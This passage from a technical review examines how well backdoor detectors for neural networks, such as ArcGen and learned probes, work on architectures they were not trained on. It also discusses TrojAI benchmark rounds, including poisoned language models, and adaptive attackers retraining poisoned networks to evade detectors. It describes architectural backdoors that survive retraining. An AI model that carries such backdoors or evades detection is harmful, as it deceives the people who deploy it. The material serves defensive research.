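The second column is an inference from the scores. A later experiment in the same paper trained on the simple CNN and SENet18 and gave numbers similar to those in the second and fourth rows. SENet18 is a ResNet-18 that also learns how much weight to give each channel, which may be why adding it to the training set helped with ResNet-18 too. MobileNetV2, a compact architecture designed for phones, was not used for training in any row.

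Because AUC depends only on ranking, a badly placed threshold can't explain the scores on MobileNetV2. The responses that separate poisoned simple CNNs from clean ones therefore either don't separate MobileNetV2s or separate them in the reverse order. In a later test, Kolouri and colleagues' detector had an AUC of 0.32 on the EfficientNetB0 architecture, so it usually ranked clean networks above poisoned ones.

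Yang and colleagues explain the drop by showing that the same probes produce different outputs in different architectures. In their two-dimensional maps of the features, each architecture forms its own clusters. They also use differences in test accuracy as a sign of this divergence, but accuracy is a poor measure of it, since clean ResNet-18s and MobileNetV2s have almost the same accuracy on traffic signs (97.0% and 96.8%).

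### How ArcGen works

ArcGen, the detector that Yang and colleagues propose, keeps the learned probes and adds a small network between the outputs and the detector:

1. Feed the probes $z$ to a network $f$ and join the class probabilities into a vector $p$.
2. Pass $p$ through two fully connected layers $a$, the alignment layers, to get features $e = a(p)$ of the same length.
3. Pass $e$ to the detector $h$, which gives a score for poisoning.

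If ArcGen uses ten probes, as Xu and colleagues did, a traffic-sign network with 43 classes gives 430 numbers. The alignment layers then have about 1.5 million parameters, and the defender trains them on only 1,536 networks. Dropout of half the units during training limits overfitting.

Training also uses an architecture discriminator $D$, a second classifier that predicts from $e$ which architecture a network has. The defender discards it afterwards. With $n$ training networks, labels $y_j$ and architectures $G_j$, the first two losses are

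$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{det}} = \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n \ell\big(h(e_j),\,y_j\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{arch}} = -\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n \ln D_{G_j}(e_j),$$

where $\ell$ is the detector's classification loss and $D_{G_j}(e_j)$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct architecture.

The gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{det}}$ changes the probes, the alignment layers and the detector so that poisoned networks score higher and clean ones lower. The gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{arch}}$ changes the discriminator to improve its predictions, but changes the probes and alignment layers to make those predictions worse.

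A gradient reversal layer between the features and the discriminator makes this possible. Ganin and Lempitsky introduced it in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), for classifiers that have to work on a new kind of data, or domain. In ArcGen, each architecture is a domain. The layer passes data forward unchanged, but during training it multiplies the gradient coming back by $-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ sets how strongly training discourages features that reveal the domain. As *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) explains, this makes the features of different domains as hard as possible for the discriminator to tell apart.

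Suppose the discriminator gives a ResNet-18 a probability of 0.8 of being a ResNet-18, for a loss of $-\ln 0.8 = 0.22$. Its own update raises the 0.8, while the reversed gradient changes the probes and alignment layers to lower it. If the features of three equally common architectures become indistinguishable, the discriminator can do no better than one third for each, and its loss is $\ln 3 = 1.10$. (The paper's pseudocode has the wrong sign in the discriminator's update, which would train it to guess wrong, but the equation in the text is correct.)

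The third loss compares individual networks. The defender poisons networks of several architectures with the same trigger and target class, which gives a set $T$ of $n_T$ networks for each attack. The loss is the average cosine distance between their features, added up over all the sets:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{same}} = \sum_T \frac{1}{n_T(n_T-1)}\sum_{\substack{k,l\in T\\ k\neq l}}\left(1-\frac{e_k\cdot e_l}{\lVert e_k\rVert\,\lVert e_l\rVert}\right).$$

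For example, the features $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ are 0.29 apart, while $(1,0)$ and $(2,0)$ are 0 apart because the distance depends only on direction. If a ResNet-18 and a simple CNN were poisoned with the same attack, the gradient of the loss turns their features towards each other. ArcGen applies this loss only to poisoned networks, on every fifth pass through the training networks.

Finally, Yang and colleagues masked randomly chosen weights of the training networks (set them to zero) to imitate changes in architecture. Masking 1% of the weights in the narrow MNIST network would zero about 2,800. Like the dropout that Kolouri and colleagues used, masking can't imitate added layers or a different activation function.

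### Results on unseen architectures

Yang and colleagues trained 16,896 networks. For MNIST, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, the defender had 256 clean and 256 poisoned networks of each seen architecture (the simple CNN, SENet18 and ResNet-18). The defender also had 45% of each dataset's training images, compared with the 2% that Xu and colleagues allowed. The table shows the AUC of Xu and colleagues' detector, then ArcGen's, on the three unseen architectures.

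| Images and attack | MobileNetV2 | ShuffleNetV2 | EfficientNetB0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, BadNets | 0.57 → 0.94 | 0.52 → 0.84 | 0.52 → 0.62 |
| Traffic signs, Blended | 0.55 → 0.97 | 0.77 → 0.86 | 0.48 → 0.57 |
| MNIST, BadNets | 0.61 → 0.83 | 0.82 → 0.82 | 0.58 → 0.79 |
| MNIST, Blended | 0.69 → 0.90 | 0.83 → 0.89 | 0.82 → 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 0.58 → 0.85 | 0.58 → 0.88 | 0.52 → 0.75 |
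| CIFAR-10, Blended | 0.44 → 0.84 | 0.59 → 0.96 | 0.56 → 0.88 |

The average rises from 0.61 to 0.84 on unseen architectures and from 0.84 to 0.95 on the three seen ones, so ArcGen is partly a better detector in general. The gap between seen and unseen architectures shrinks by about half, from 0.23 to 0.11. The "up to 42.5%" improvement in the paper's abstract is the largest single gain, in percentage points, and occurs for MobileNetV2 with blended triggers on traffic signs.

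Xu and colleagues' detector, a baseline here, scored between 0.68 and 0.77 on CIFAR-10 networks with architectures seen in training. In their own paper, they reported 0.92 and 0.95, but they trained the detector on more shadow models, all of one architecture.

Yang and colleagues also report an overall score, apparently the AUC when networks of all architectures are ranked together. On CIFAR-10 with BadNets, ArcGen's overall score was 0.80, although its six separate AUCs average 0.88. If the scores it gives individual networks were comparable across architectures, the two figures should be close. The difference suggests that ArcGen still tends to score some architectures higher than others, so a user who applies a single threshold to all of them will make more mistakes than the separate AUCs suggest.

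For ten ImageNet classes, the seen architectures were ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, with 64 clean and 64 poisoned networks of each. The unseen architectures included three vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches and are structured very differently from CNNs.

| Unseen architecture | BadNets, Xu and colleagues | BadNets, ArcGen | Blended, Xu and colleagues | Blended, ArcGen |
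|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENet18 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| ViT-L/32 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

With 64 poisoned networks per test and a similar number of clean ones, the margin of error on an AUC of 0.85 is about ±0.07, so some of these gains could be chance. How difficult an architecture is also depends on more than whether it appeared in training. Xu and colleagues' detector, which had no alignment, scored between 0.85 and 0.92 on transformers with blended triggers but only 0.58 on ResNet-18s, even though that architecture was in its training set. The transformers all started from pretrained weights, so clean ones may behave very much alike, which would make poisoned ones easier to spot.

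ArcGen also outperformed Xu and colleagues' detector on triggers absent from training. On the three unseen architectures, its AUC was 0.88–0.90 for faint stripes on MNIST images, 0.72–0.92 for WaNet's warping of traffic-sign images, and 0.74–0.94 for a trigger that reduces the number of colours in traffic-sign images. But on seen architectures, Xu and colleagues' detector was slightly better at detecting WaNet.

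ArcGen generalized less well to new classes. When Yang and colleagues trained it on networks for ten ImageNet classes and tested it on networks for ten different classes, its AUC on ViT-L/32 with blended triggers fell from 0.95 to 0.68. If the number of classes changes, the defender has to retrain ArcGen, because its alignment layers accept only one input length.

### Which parts of ArcGen matter

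Yang and colleagues removed parts of ArcGen one at a time, using the traffic-sign networks. These are the AUCs for BadNets:

| Version | SENet18 (seen) | MobileNetV2 | ShuffleNetV2 | EfficientNetB0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Without the cosine loss | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Without the discriminator loss | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Without either loss | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
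| Without random masking | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Without the alignment layers | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Either alignment loss alone produces most of the improvement. With neither, ArcGen does about as well as Xu and colleagues' detector, so the extra layers and the masking contribute little unless at least one of the losses is used. This is good evidence that alignment causes the improvement, at least for MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2.

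The last row is harder to interpret. Applying the alignment losses directly to the raw outputs fails. Only the probes can then change to satisfy these losses, and the same probes also have to bring out the poisoning. The detector's own loss stops improving in the training curves, which fits this explanation. Yang and colleagues take this result to show that the alignment layers are essential, but Xu and colleagues' detector scores 0.87 on SENet18 without such layers.

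### The choice of training architectures

Yang and colleagues repeated the test with eight combinations of seen architectures, always keeping EfficientNetB0 and ShuffleNetV2 unseen. The last column shows whether the choice of combination affects a detector without alignment.

| Architectures in training | ArcGen, ShuffleNetV2 | ArcGen, EfficientNetB0 | Xu and colleagues, EfficientNetB0 |
|---|---|---|---|
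| Simple CNN, SENet18 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Simple CNN, SENet18, ResNet-18 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Simple CNN, MobileNetV2 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Simple CNN, SENet18, MobileNetV2 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Simple CNN, ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| SENet18, ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| All four | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

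Including MobileNetV2 in training matters more than the number of training architectures. ArcGen's AUC on EfficientNetB0 is at least 0.73 with MobileNetV2 and at most 0.62 without it. EfficientNetB0 consists mostly of the same kind of block as MobileNetV2, and ShuffleNetV2, like MobileNetV2, uses convolutions that filter each channel separately. A defender can therefore expect much better results after training on a close relative of the suspect model's architecture.

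Adding an architecture can also make detection worse. When the simple CNN is added to the best set of three, ArcGen's AUC on EfficientNetB0 falls from 0.90 to 0.73. Yang and colleagues note that more architectures don't always help and leave the reason to future work. Alignment can't be the whole reason, since the AUC of Xu and colleagues' detector also drops, from 0.68 to 0.56. Poisoned simple CNNs are easy to recognise, so perhaps the probes end up tuned to patterns that work mainly for that architecture.

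### Whether alignment extends to a new architecture

Yang and colleagues justify the alignment layers with the universal approximation theorem, which states that a large enough neural network can approximate essentially any function. If some function aligns the architectures used in training, the layers can in principle represent it. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find this function, or that the function will also align an architecture not used in training.

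As an example of what can go wrong, suppose each network gives a single output, and the alignment layer has learned to map 1 to 0, 2 to 1, 3 to 0 and 4 to 1, with straight lines in between. A small ReLU network can represent this function.

| Architecture | Clean output | Poisoned output | Clean feature | Poisoned feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (seen) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B (seen) | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
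| C (unseen) | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The features of A and B match perfectly, so the discriminator can do no better than chance and the detector makes no mistakes. For C, clean and poisoned networks get the same feature, although their outputs differ as much as in A and B.

A second probe could allow a better solution. Suppose clean networks give the same output on both probes, and poisoning adds 1 to the first output only. Subtracting the second output from the first then gives 0 for every clean network and 1 for every poisoned one, in all three architectures. On A and B, this solution has the same training losses as the one that fails on C, so only a test on unseen architectures can show which of the two ArcGen has learned. ArcGen's results, from 0.57 to 0.97, suggest that it learns some features that carry over to new architectures and some that don't.

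Even matching the features of the new architecture directly would not guarantee success. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which matching makes detection impossible. In terms of networks, suppose a measurement ranges from −1 to 0 in a seen architecture, with poisoned networks above −0.5, and from 1 to 2 in an unseen architecture, with poisoned networks below 1.5. Before matching, the rule that a network is poisoned exactly when its measurement is between −0.5 and 1.5 works for both architectures.

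Adding 1 to the first architecture's measurements and subtracting 1 from the second's aligns them perfectly, with both ranging from 0 to 1. But poisoned networks are then above 0.5 in the first architecture and below 0.5 in the second. Any rule that classifies a value correctly for one architecture misclassifies it for the other, so the rule's two error rates add up to 1.

ArcGen's discriminator loss allows such a mismatch because it compares all the networks of one architecture with all those of another, without separating clean from poisoned. The detector's loss prevents the mismatch by using the networks' labels, but only for architectures seen in training. The methods Zhao and colleagues analyse also have unlabelled examples from the new domain, whereas ArcGen has no examples from the unseen architecture.

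### When architecture and poisoning are correlated

Removing architecture from the features can also remove part of the evidence of poisoning. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for any detector whose features come from two domains $S$ and $T$, the error rates $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ satisfy

$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T \;\ge\; \tfrac12\Big(d(Y_S,Y_T)-d(Z_S,Z_T)\Big)^2$$

whenever the bracket is not negative. Here $d$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. $Y$ stands for the labels and $Z$ for the features.

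In the earlier collection, 70% of the VGGs and 30% of the SqueezeNets were poisoned. Suppose the features are perfectly aligned, so that both architectures have the same distribution of features. The distance between the label distributions is 0.34, which implies that the error rates on the two architectures add up to at least 0.06. A direct argument gives a much higher minimum. Because the feature distributions are the same, the detector flags the same share of each architecture. If it flags 50%, for example, it misclassifies at least 20% of the VGGs and at least 20% of the SqueezeNets. Whatever share it flags, the two error rates add up to at least 0.40.

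*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that learning invariant features is "fundamentally flawed" when the label shares differ between domains. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by training equal numbers of clean and poisoned networks for every seen architecture. A defender who trains shadow models can always do the same, but one working with an existing collection may have to discard networks or weight them unequally.

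Longer training can make the problem worse. Zhao and colleagues applied domain-adversarial training to three collections of digit images with different shares of each digit. Accuracy on the new collection rose quickly in fewer than ten iterations, then slowly declined while accuracy on the original collection kept improving. A defender without labelled networks of the new architecture would not notice such a decline. Yang and colleagues do not report how ArcGen's AUC on unseen architectures changes during training, and they give the length of training as 90 passes in one place and 300 in another.

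*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) adds that strict invariance can be unnecessary. In its examples, ordinary training on the original domain does better on the new one than invariant features do, particularly when the two domains already overlap. It also notes that the features must still predict the label, and that a transformation that can't be undone may lose the information needed to do so. ArcGen's alignment layers can't be undone because they use ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero.

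### Attackers who know the detector

Yang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could make the trace of poisoning depend on architecture. They added a term to the attacker's training loss that pulled together the features of poisoned networks with the same architecture and pushed apart those of networks with different architectures. With this term, the trigger almost never worked. They conclude that most traces of poisoning do not depend on architecture, but the evidence is weak because the test used five sets of three networks, and the added term may have been too strong for the networks to learn the trigger.

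In a second test, the attacker retrained a poisoned network to resemble a clean one at one of three stages. ArcGen's overall AUC stayed at 0.87 when the attacker tried to match the clean network's outputs on the probes, but fell to 0.71 when the attacker matched the features and to 0.69 when the attacker matched the detector's score. Networks with identical outputs on the probes get identical scores, so the unchanged AUC reflects the attacker's failure to match those outputs closely more than ArcGen's robustness. For Xu and colleagues' detector, the AUC fell to 0.60 when the attacker matched outputs and to 0.39 when the attacker matched scores.

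### Alternatives to invariant features

A defender who knows the suspect network's architecture can avoid the problem by training shadow models with that architecture. On Yang and colleagues' eight-GPU machine, training 256 clean and 256 poisoned shadow models of one architecture takes 16 hours. Training them for the three architectures used for ArcGen took 48 hours, and training ArcGen itself took another 3.5 hours. ArcGen therefore takes longer for a single suspect network, and saves time only if the defender expects suspect networks of more than three architectures, all trained for the same task.

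The published scores are not enough to tell which option detects more poisoned models. Xu and colleagues' detector scored between 0.80 and 0.88 on MobileNetV2 when that was one of several architectures in training, while ArcGen scored 0.94 without training on it. But Yang and colleagues do not report results for a detector trained only on MobileNetV2s. Such a detector might do as well as ArcGen, because on the simple CNN, Xu and colleagues' detector scored 0.98 when that was apparently the only architecture in training, and ArcGen scored 0.99.

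A defender with black-box access may not know the architecture. Xu and colleagues mention earlier work that inferred a network's structure from its outputs, and the clusters in Yang and colleagues' maps suggest that the defender could often do the same here. The defender could then choose the detector for the most likely architecture.

Separate detectors for each architecture can also use the weights, as in Huster and colleagues' linear method. Each detector is trained on only one architecture, so it can't learn misleading differences between architectures. But each one needs its own set of labelled networks.

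A cheaper option is to normalise the features within each architecture. The defender trains some clean networks of the suspect's architecture $G$, computes the mean $\mu_G$ and standard deviation $\sigma_G$ of each feature, and replaces $r$ with

$$\tilde r = \frac{r-\mu_G}{\sigma_G}.$$

Normalising an architecture's outputs against those of its clean networks requires no poisoned networks of that architecture. In the example with clean and poisoned outputs of 1 and 2 for A, 3 and 4 for B, and 2.5 and 3.5 for C, subtracting the clean mean gives 0 and 1 for all three. But normalisation corrects only differences in level and spread. If poisoning changes different features in MobileNetV2 than in the simple CNN, as the AUC of 0.47 suggests, the two will still not be comparable. The reference networks also have to be clean. If the defender computed the mean from a batch that might contain poisoned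 networks and flagged every network above it, roughly half the networks would be false alarms when the batch was entirely clean.

Comparing classes within a network avoids comparing architectures. Fields and colleagues do this with the rows of the final layer, as described earlier. MM-BD, a detector that Yang and colleagues tested alongside ArcGen, looks for a class whose score can exceed all the others by an unusually large margin. It needs no networks to train on, but its results still depend heavily on the architecture. For BadNets on traffic signs, its AUC was 0.96 on ResNet-18, 0.49 on EfficientNetB0, and between 0.47 and 0.53 on the three vision transformers.

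In *Lie Detector*, a customer pays two independent providers to train networks for the same task, then looks for inconsistencies between the networks. To compare different architectures, the method uses centred kernel alignment, which records how similar each network's features are for every pair of images. With 100 images, this gives a 100×100 table for any network, whatever its width or depth. The comparison helps to reconstruct the trigger, so the customer doesn't need a collection of labelled networks. However, someone who has only one downloaded network can't use the method.

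## How the claims are tested across architectures

Researchers say that a detector works across architectures on the strength of three quite different experiments:

- In a single-architecture test, they train and test a detector on one architecture, then repeat the whole procedure on the next.
- In a mixed test, one detector learns from several architectures, and its test networks have those same architectures.
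- In a held-out test, they keep every network of at least one architecture out of training and then test the detector on those networks.

A single-architecture test shows that a defender can reuse the procedure, but it doesn't require a common vector space because no detector compares networks of different architectures. A mixed test requires a common space, though the detector may still have learned a separate rule for each architecture. Only a held-out test resembles the situation of a user who downloads a network with an architecture the detector was not trained on.

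The AUC also depends on whether researchers compute it for each architecture separately or for all networks together. Suppose a detector gives a clean SqueezeNet 0.1, a poisoned SqueezeNet 0.2, a clean VGG 0.3 and a poisoned VGG 0.4. The AUC is 1 within each architecture but 0.75 for all four networks together, because the clean VGG scores higher than the poisoned SqueezeNet. Separate AUCs hide this problem, as they apparently did for ArcGen.

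The table below gives the hardest test on which each detector scored clearly above chance on poisoned image networks. One detector, from *Odyssey* (Edraki, Karim and colleagues, 2020), has not been described yet. It searches for a single change to the input that pushes a batch of images across a network's decision boundary, then adds the same change to other images and counts the errors. A poisoned network is expected to make more errors.

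| Method | Access needed | What fixes the vector's length | Hardest test passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer statistics (StatNN) | Weights | Seven statistics per array, same layers in every network | Single-architecture |
| Norms and singular values (ICSI) | Weights | A few statistics per array | Mixed, if one classifier served each round |
| Layer histograms (SRI) | Weights | Averaging over layers | Mixed |
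| Sorted weights (Huster and colleagues) | Weights | A separate classifier for each architecture | Single-architecture |
| Q-test (Fields and colleagues) | Final-layer weights | One number per network | Mixed |
| DFBScanner (Yu and colleagues) | Final-layer weights | One score per class | Single-architecture |
| Random projection (Hossain and Oates) | Weights | 2,000 numbers for each of a set number of layers | Mixed |
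| TEN-GUARD (Hossain and Oates) | Final-layer activations, example images | Random projection | Single-architecture |
| Topological features (Zheng and colleagues) | Activations, clean images | Twelve features of the correlation graph | Single-architecture |
| Graph metanetworks (Kalogeropoulos and colleagues) | Weights and wiring | Pooling over the graph | Single-architecture |
| Cassandra (Zhang and colleagues) | Gradients, clean images | 3,074 measurements of two perturbations | Mixed |
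| Shared change to the input (*Odyssey*) | Gradients, clean images | One error rate | Mixed |
| One-pixel signature (Huang and colleagues) | Outputs | Pixels × classes | Held-out |
| Learned probes (Kolouri and colleagues) | Outputs | Probes × classes | Held-out |
| Learned probes (Xu and colleagues) | Outputs | Probes × classes | Held-out |
| ArcGen (Yang and colleagues) | Outputs | Probes × classes | Held-out |

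All four detectors that have passed a held-out test work from a network's outputs. Most developers of weight-based detectors did not run such a test on poisoned networks. Hossain and Oates came closest when they moved a detector between MNIST and TrojAI networks, but the images and triggers changed along with the architecture. Passing once is also not conclusive, since both kinds of learned probes passed in their developers' experiments, but Yang and colleagues later found them close to chance on MobileNetV2.

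The Q-test and the *Odyssey* detector don't learn from labelled networks, so there is nothing to hold out of training. The equivalent test would be to fix their thresholds before looking at a new architecture.

### Shortcuts that raise the score

A detector can score well without recognising poisoning if something else about the networks predicts the label. Architecture can predict it, as in the earlier example of VGGs and SqueezeNets, and so can differences in training. If poisoned networks are slightly less accurate than clean ones, a detector can learn to pick out badly trained networks instead. Reese and colleagues call accuracy a significant confounder.

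The TrojAI evaluators looked for such cues among the clean networks that at least half of the teams' best detectors had misclassified. In the February 2021 image round, these were 6 of the 144 clean test networks, and most had undergone the strongest adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately altered images to make it harder to fool. In the next round, on sentiment in text, there were 36 such networks, half of them trained on the same one of eleven datasets. This evidence is only suggestive because the evaluators tested each training setting separately at the 95% level, so about one irrelevant setting in twenty would appear significant by chance.

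Scores also rise when the training and test sets contain closely related networks. If all the networks in a collection are fine-tuned from one original, a weight-based detector only has to recognise suspicious changes to that original, which Reese and colleagues consider significantly easier. A good score on such a collection gives little indication of how the detector would do on networks trained from random weights, let alone on a new architecture. Counting the same training run several times also inflates a test, as in the 2026 ResNet-18 experiment, which used five saved copies of each network.

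Testing on a narrow range of attacks can hide a failure completely. Edraki and colleagues estimated each network's margin, the average distance an image has to move before its predicted class changes. They compared clean networks with networks poisoned by many-to-one attacks (a single target class), many-to-many attacks (the all-to-all attack) or a mixture of the two.

| Images | Clean | Many-to-one | Many-to-many | Mixed attack |
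|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.06 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Many-to-one poisoning lowers the margin on all three datasets, but many-to-many poisoning raises it on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. A detector that treats a small margin as a sign of poisoning would therefore rate the many-to-many CIFAR-10 networks as less likely to be poisoned than the clean ones, an error that would not appear in a collection with only many-to-one attacks.

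Most collections also leave out attacks that work only some of the time. In one TrojAI round on large language models, the evaluators accepted a poisoned model only if its triggers worked more than 95% of the time, and four teams' detectors separated the test models perfectly. When Reese and colleagues tried the same detectors on models with weaker triggers, the results varied widely and the worst was about as good as guessing, although the comparison used only 12 models. Weak triggers don't always defeat a detector, however. In a question-answering round, the same kind of change lowered the median AUC by less than 0.05.

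Small test sets give imprecise AUCs. For an AUC of 0.85, a margin of error of ±0.05 requires about 116 poisoned and 116 clean networks for each held-out architecture. Even then, the architectures are a small sample. ArcGen's AUCs on three held-out architectures ranged from 0.62 to 0.94 for one attack on traffic-sign networks. If those three were a random sample of all architectures, the 95% margin of error on their average would be about ±0.4. Training more networks of the same three architectures would hardly reduce it.

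### How Odysseus and TrojAI guard against shortcuts

Edraki and colleagues built Odysseus, a collection of 3,460 networks, to cover a wider range of attacks than earlier collections. About half are clean. The CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST networks are DenseNets, GoogLeNets, VGG19s and ResNet-18s, and the MNIST networks use four small CNN designs. The researchers trained every network from scratch to avoid bias from a shared starting point, and kept poisoned networks only if their accuracy on clean images was close to that of clean networks.

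Odysseus covers 47 trigger patterns at random positions, colour filters that change the whole image, and all three kinds of attack in the margin table. The public part of Kolouri and colleagues' collection is slightly larger, with 3,600 networks, but Edraki and colleagues describe it as having a single architecture and only attacks that make a network mistake one class for one other. Odysseus is still narrow in some respects, since its attacks poisoned 15–20% of the training images and it contains no photographs larger than CIFAR-10's 32×32 pixels.

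Edraki and colleagues compared their detector with learned probes on several collections. The table shows accuracy in per cent, where guessing would give about 50.

| Collection | Architectures | Kolouri and colleagues' probes | Xu and colleagues' probes | *Odyssey* detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolouri and colleagues' Tiny-ImageNet networks | 1 | 96.5 | 53.4 | 75.6 |
| Odysseus, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 68.6 | 92.5 | 98.7 |
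| TrojAI, preliminary set | 3 | 62.5 | 65.1 | 85.0 |
| TrojAI, June 2020 | 3 | 56.9 | 57.5 | 83.4 |
| TrojAI, August 2020 | More than 20 | 54.0 | 49.0 | 73.0 |

The comparison comes from the developers of a rival detector, who attribute the poor Odysseus score of Kolouri and colleagues' probes to the mixture of architectures. The probes' accuracy is far higher on the single-architecture collection than on any other, which fits this explanation. But Xu and colleagues' probes, which work in nearly the same way, did badly on that collection and well on Odysseus, so the number of architectures can't fully explain the results. When the developers ran Xu and colleagues' method in its original black-box form, its accuracy on Odysseus fell from 92.5% to 64.2%.

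New triggers reduced the learned probes' accuracy further. On CIFAR-10 networks poisoned with colour filters that the detectors had not seen, the two kinds of learned probes were 63% and 61% accurate, while the *Odyssey* detector, which has no training triggers to memorise, stayed at 97%. However, it was only 61% accurate on the adversarially trained networks of TrojAI's December 2020 round. Edraki and colleagues attribute this partly to having just five images per class.

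The TrojAI evaluators took similar precautions. They trained networks from scratch whenever they could, which gave each its own random starting weights. They also put triggers on correctly labeled images of classes the attack was not meant to affect, so that a network could not learn to react to the patch alone. They excluded 28,235 networks from the official sets, some because they were surplus and others because they failed the accuracy requirements.

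Teams could submit a new detector about every twelve hours, so they could have tuned their detectors to the hidden test networks by trial and error. To check for this, the evaluators kept a second hidden set, the holdout set. In the February 2021 round, several detectors did better on the training networks than on the hidden ones, a sign of overfitting. These detectors did no better on the test set than on the holdout set, so the teams had apparently not used repeated submissions to tune them to the test set.

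These precautions make mixed tests more trustworthy, but mixed tests still don't hold out an architecture from training. Edraki and colleagues trained the learned probes on 80% of the Odysseus CIFAR-10 networks and tested them on the rest, with all four architectures available for training. The same collection would also allow training on three architectures and testing on the fourth.

### Moving TrojAI detectors to other rounds and tasks

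The evaluators ran detectors from three image rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on the networks from all three rounds. Detectors from a team at the University of California San Diego did well on the December networks they were designed for and poorly on the other two sets. August detectors from a team at Purdue and Rutgers did well on the August networks, transferred slightly to the December networks and failed on the February ones. The same team's February detectors did well on the February and August networks and reasonably well on the December ones.

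This is weak evidence about new architectures, although Reese and colleagues count it as progress towards detectors that generalise. By February 2021, the teams had the training networks from both earlier rounds and could use them to design their detectors. The rounds also differed in other ways. According to Edraki and colleagues, the December networks were much like the August ones except for their adversarial training.

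The evaluators also fitted a decision tree to each detector's results to find which properties of a network predicted mistakes. Many detectors were robust to differences in architecture and training images, but much more sensitive to the learning rate, the length of training, the network's accuracy and the type of trigger. This is encouraging for mixed tests, but the teams' training sets already included these architectures.

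Reese and colleagues conclude that a technique that works on images often fails on language, and that teams needed a lot of work to adapt their detectors to each new domain. Results can also change a lot within one domain. The ICSI team's weight statistics had an AUC of 0.99 in the first two malware rounds and 0.72 in the third. The earlier networks were small and fully connected, while the third round apparently used ResNets that read network traffic as 28×28 images. But the number of training networks had also fallen, apparently from 120 to 48, so the change of architecture may not be the main cause. One goal Reese and colleagues list for future research is to develop detectors that work across tasks and architectures without much retuning.

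### False alarms when poisoning is rare

In nearly all of these tests, a large share of the networks is poisoned. Suppose instead that 1 network in 100 is poisoned, and that a detector catches 90% of the poisoned networks and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. Out of 10,000 networks, 100 are poisoned and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 clean networks. Only 90 of its 585 alarms, or about 15%, are correct. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the networks is poisoned, and the detector flags a share $t$ of the poisoned networks and a share $f$ of the clean ones, then

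$$\Pr(\text{poisoned}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi)f}.$$

A new architecture can easily lower the share of alarms that are correct. If its clean networks tend to score higher and the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 20%, only about 4% of alarms are correct when about 1% of networks are poisoned, even if the detector still catches 90% of the poisoned ones.

For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.9%. To be 95% confident that a detector's rate was below that, a defender would have to test it on about 330 clean networks without a false alarm. The test sets of the first four TrojAI image rounds had between 50 and 144 clean networks each, and Yang and colleagues' held-out tests on ImageNet had about 64 for each architecture.

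A second detector could help check the alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, about 77% of the networks flagged by both would be poisoned. If both detectors raised false alarms on the same clean networks, the figure would be 14%, no better than with one detector.

TrojAI's results suggest that different teams' detectors made some, but not all, of the same mistakes. Across its first four image rounds, at least half of the teams' best detectors misclassified 26 of the 410 clean test networks. But in the December 2020 round, combining 17 detectors from three teams gave a clearly lower cross-entropy loss than using any one team's detectors.

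### Backdoors beyond the reach of these representations

The attacks described so far all store the hidden behaviour in the weights. Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, review attacks that store it in the architecture instead, for example as an extra branch that stays inactive until the trigger appears. The branch doesn't depend on learned weights, so retraining doesn't remove it. They cite an experiment by Langford and colleagues in which such an attack still succeeded 96.2% of the time after the network was completely retrained on clean images, while the success rate of an ordinary BadNets attack fell below 2%.

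Every weight in a network with such an extra branch can come from clean training, so weight statistics, sorted weights and random projections have nothing to detect. A graph metanetwork could in principle recognise the branch because its input includes the wiring, but it would probably need similar branches in its training set. Training a representation to ignore architecture would be counterproductive because it would discard the evidence of the branch. Learned probes can reveal the branch only if one of them happens to activate it.

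TrojAI left these attacks out. (Childress and colleagues state that its fifteenth round tested them, but Reese and colleagues describe that round as question answering.) Reese and colleagues reason that a buyer can compare a network's structure with the published design and ask the supplier to justify any difference. This may be harder than it sounds, since only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added branch in a user study that Childress and colleagues cite. An attacker can also insert a branch when the network is compiled or exported, after anyone has reviewed the source code, so the buyer needs to inspect the version that will run.

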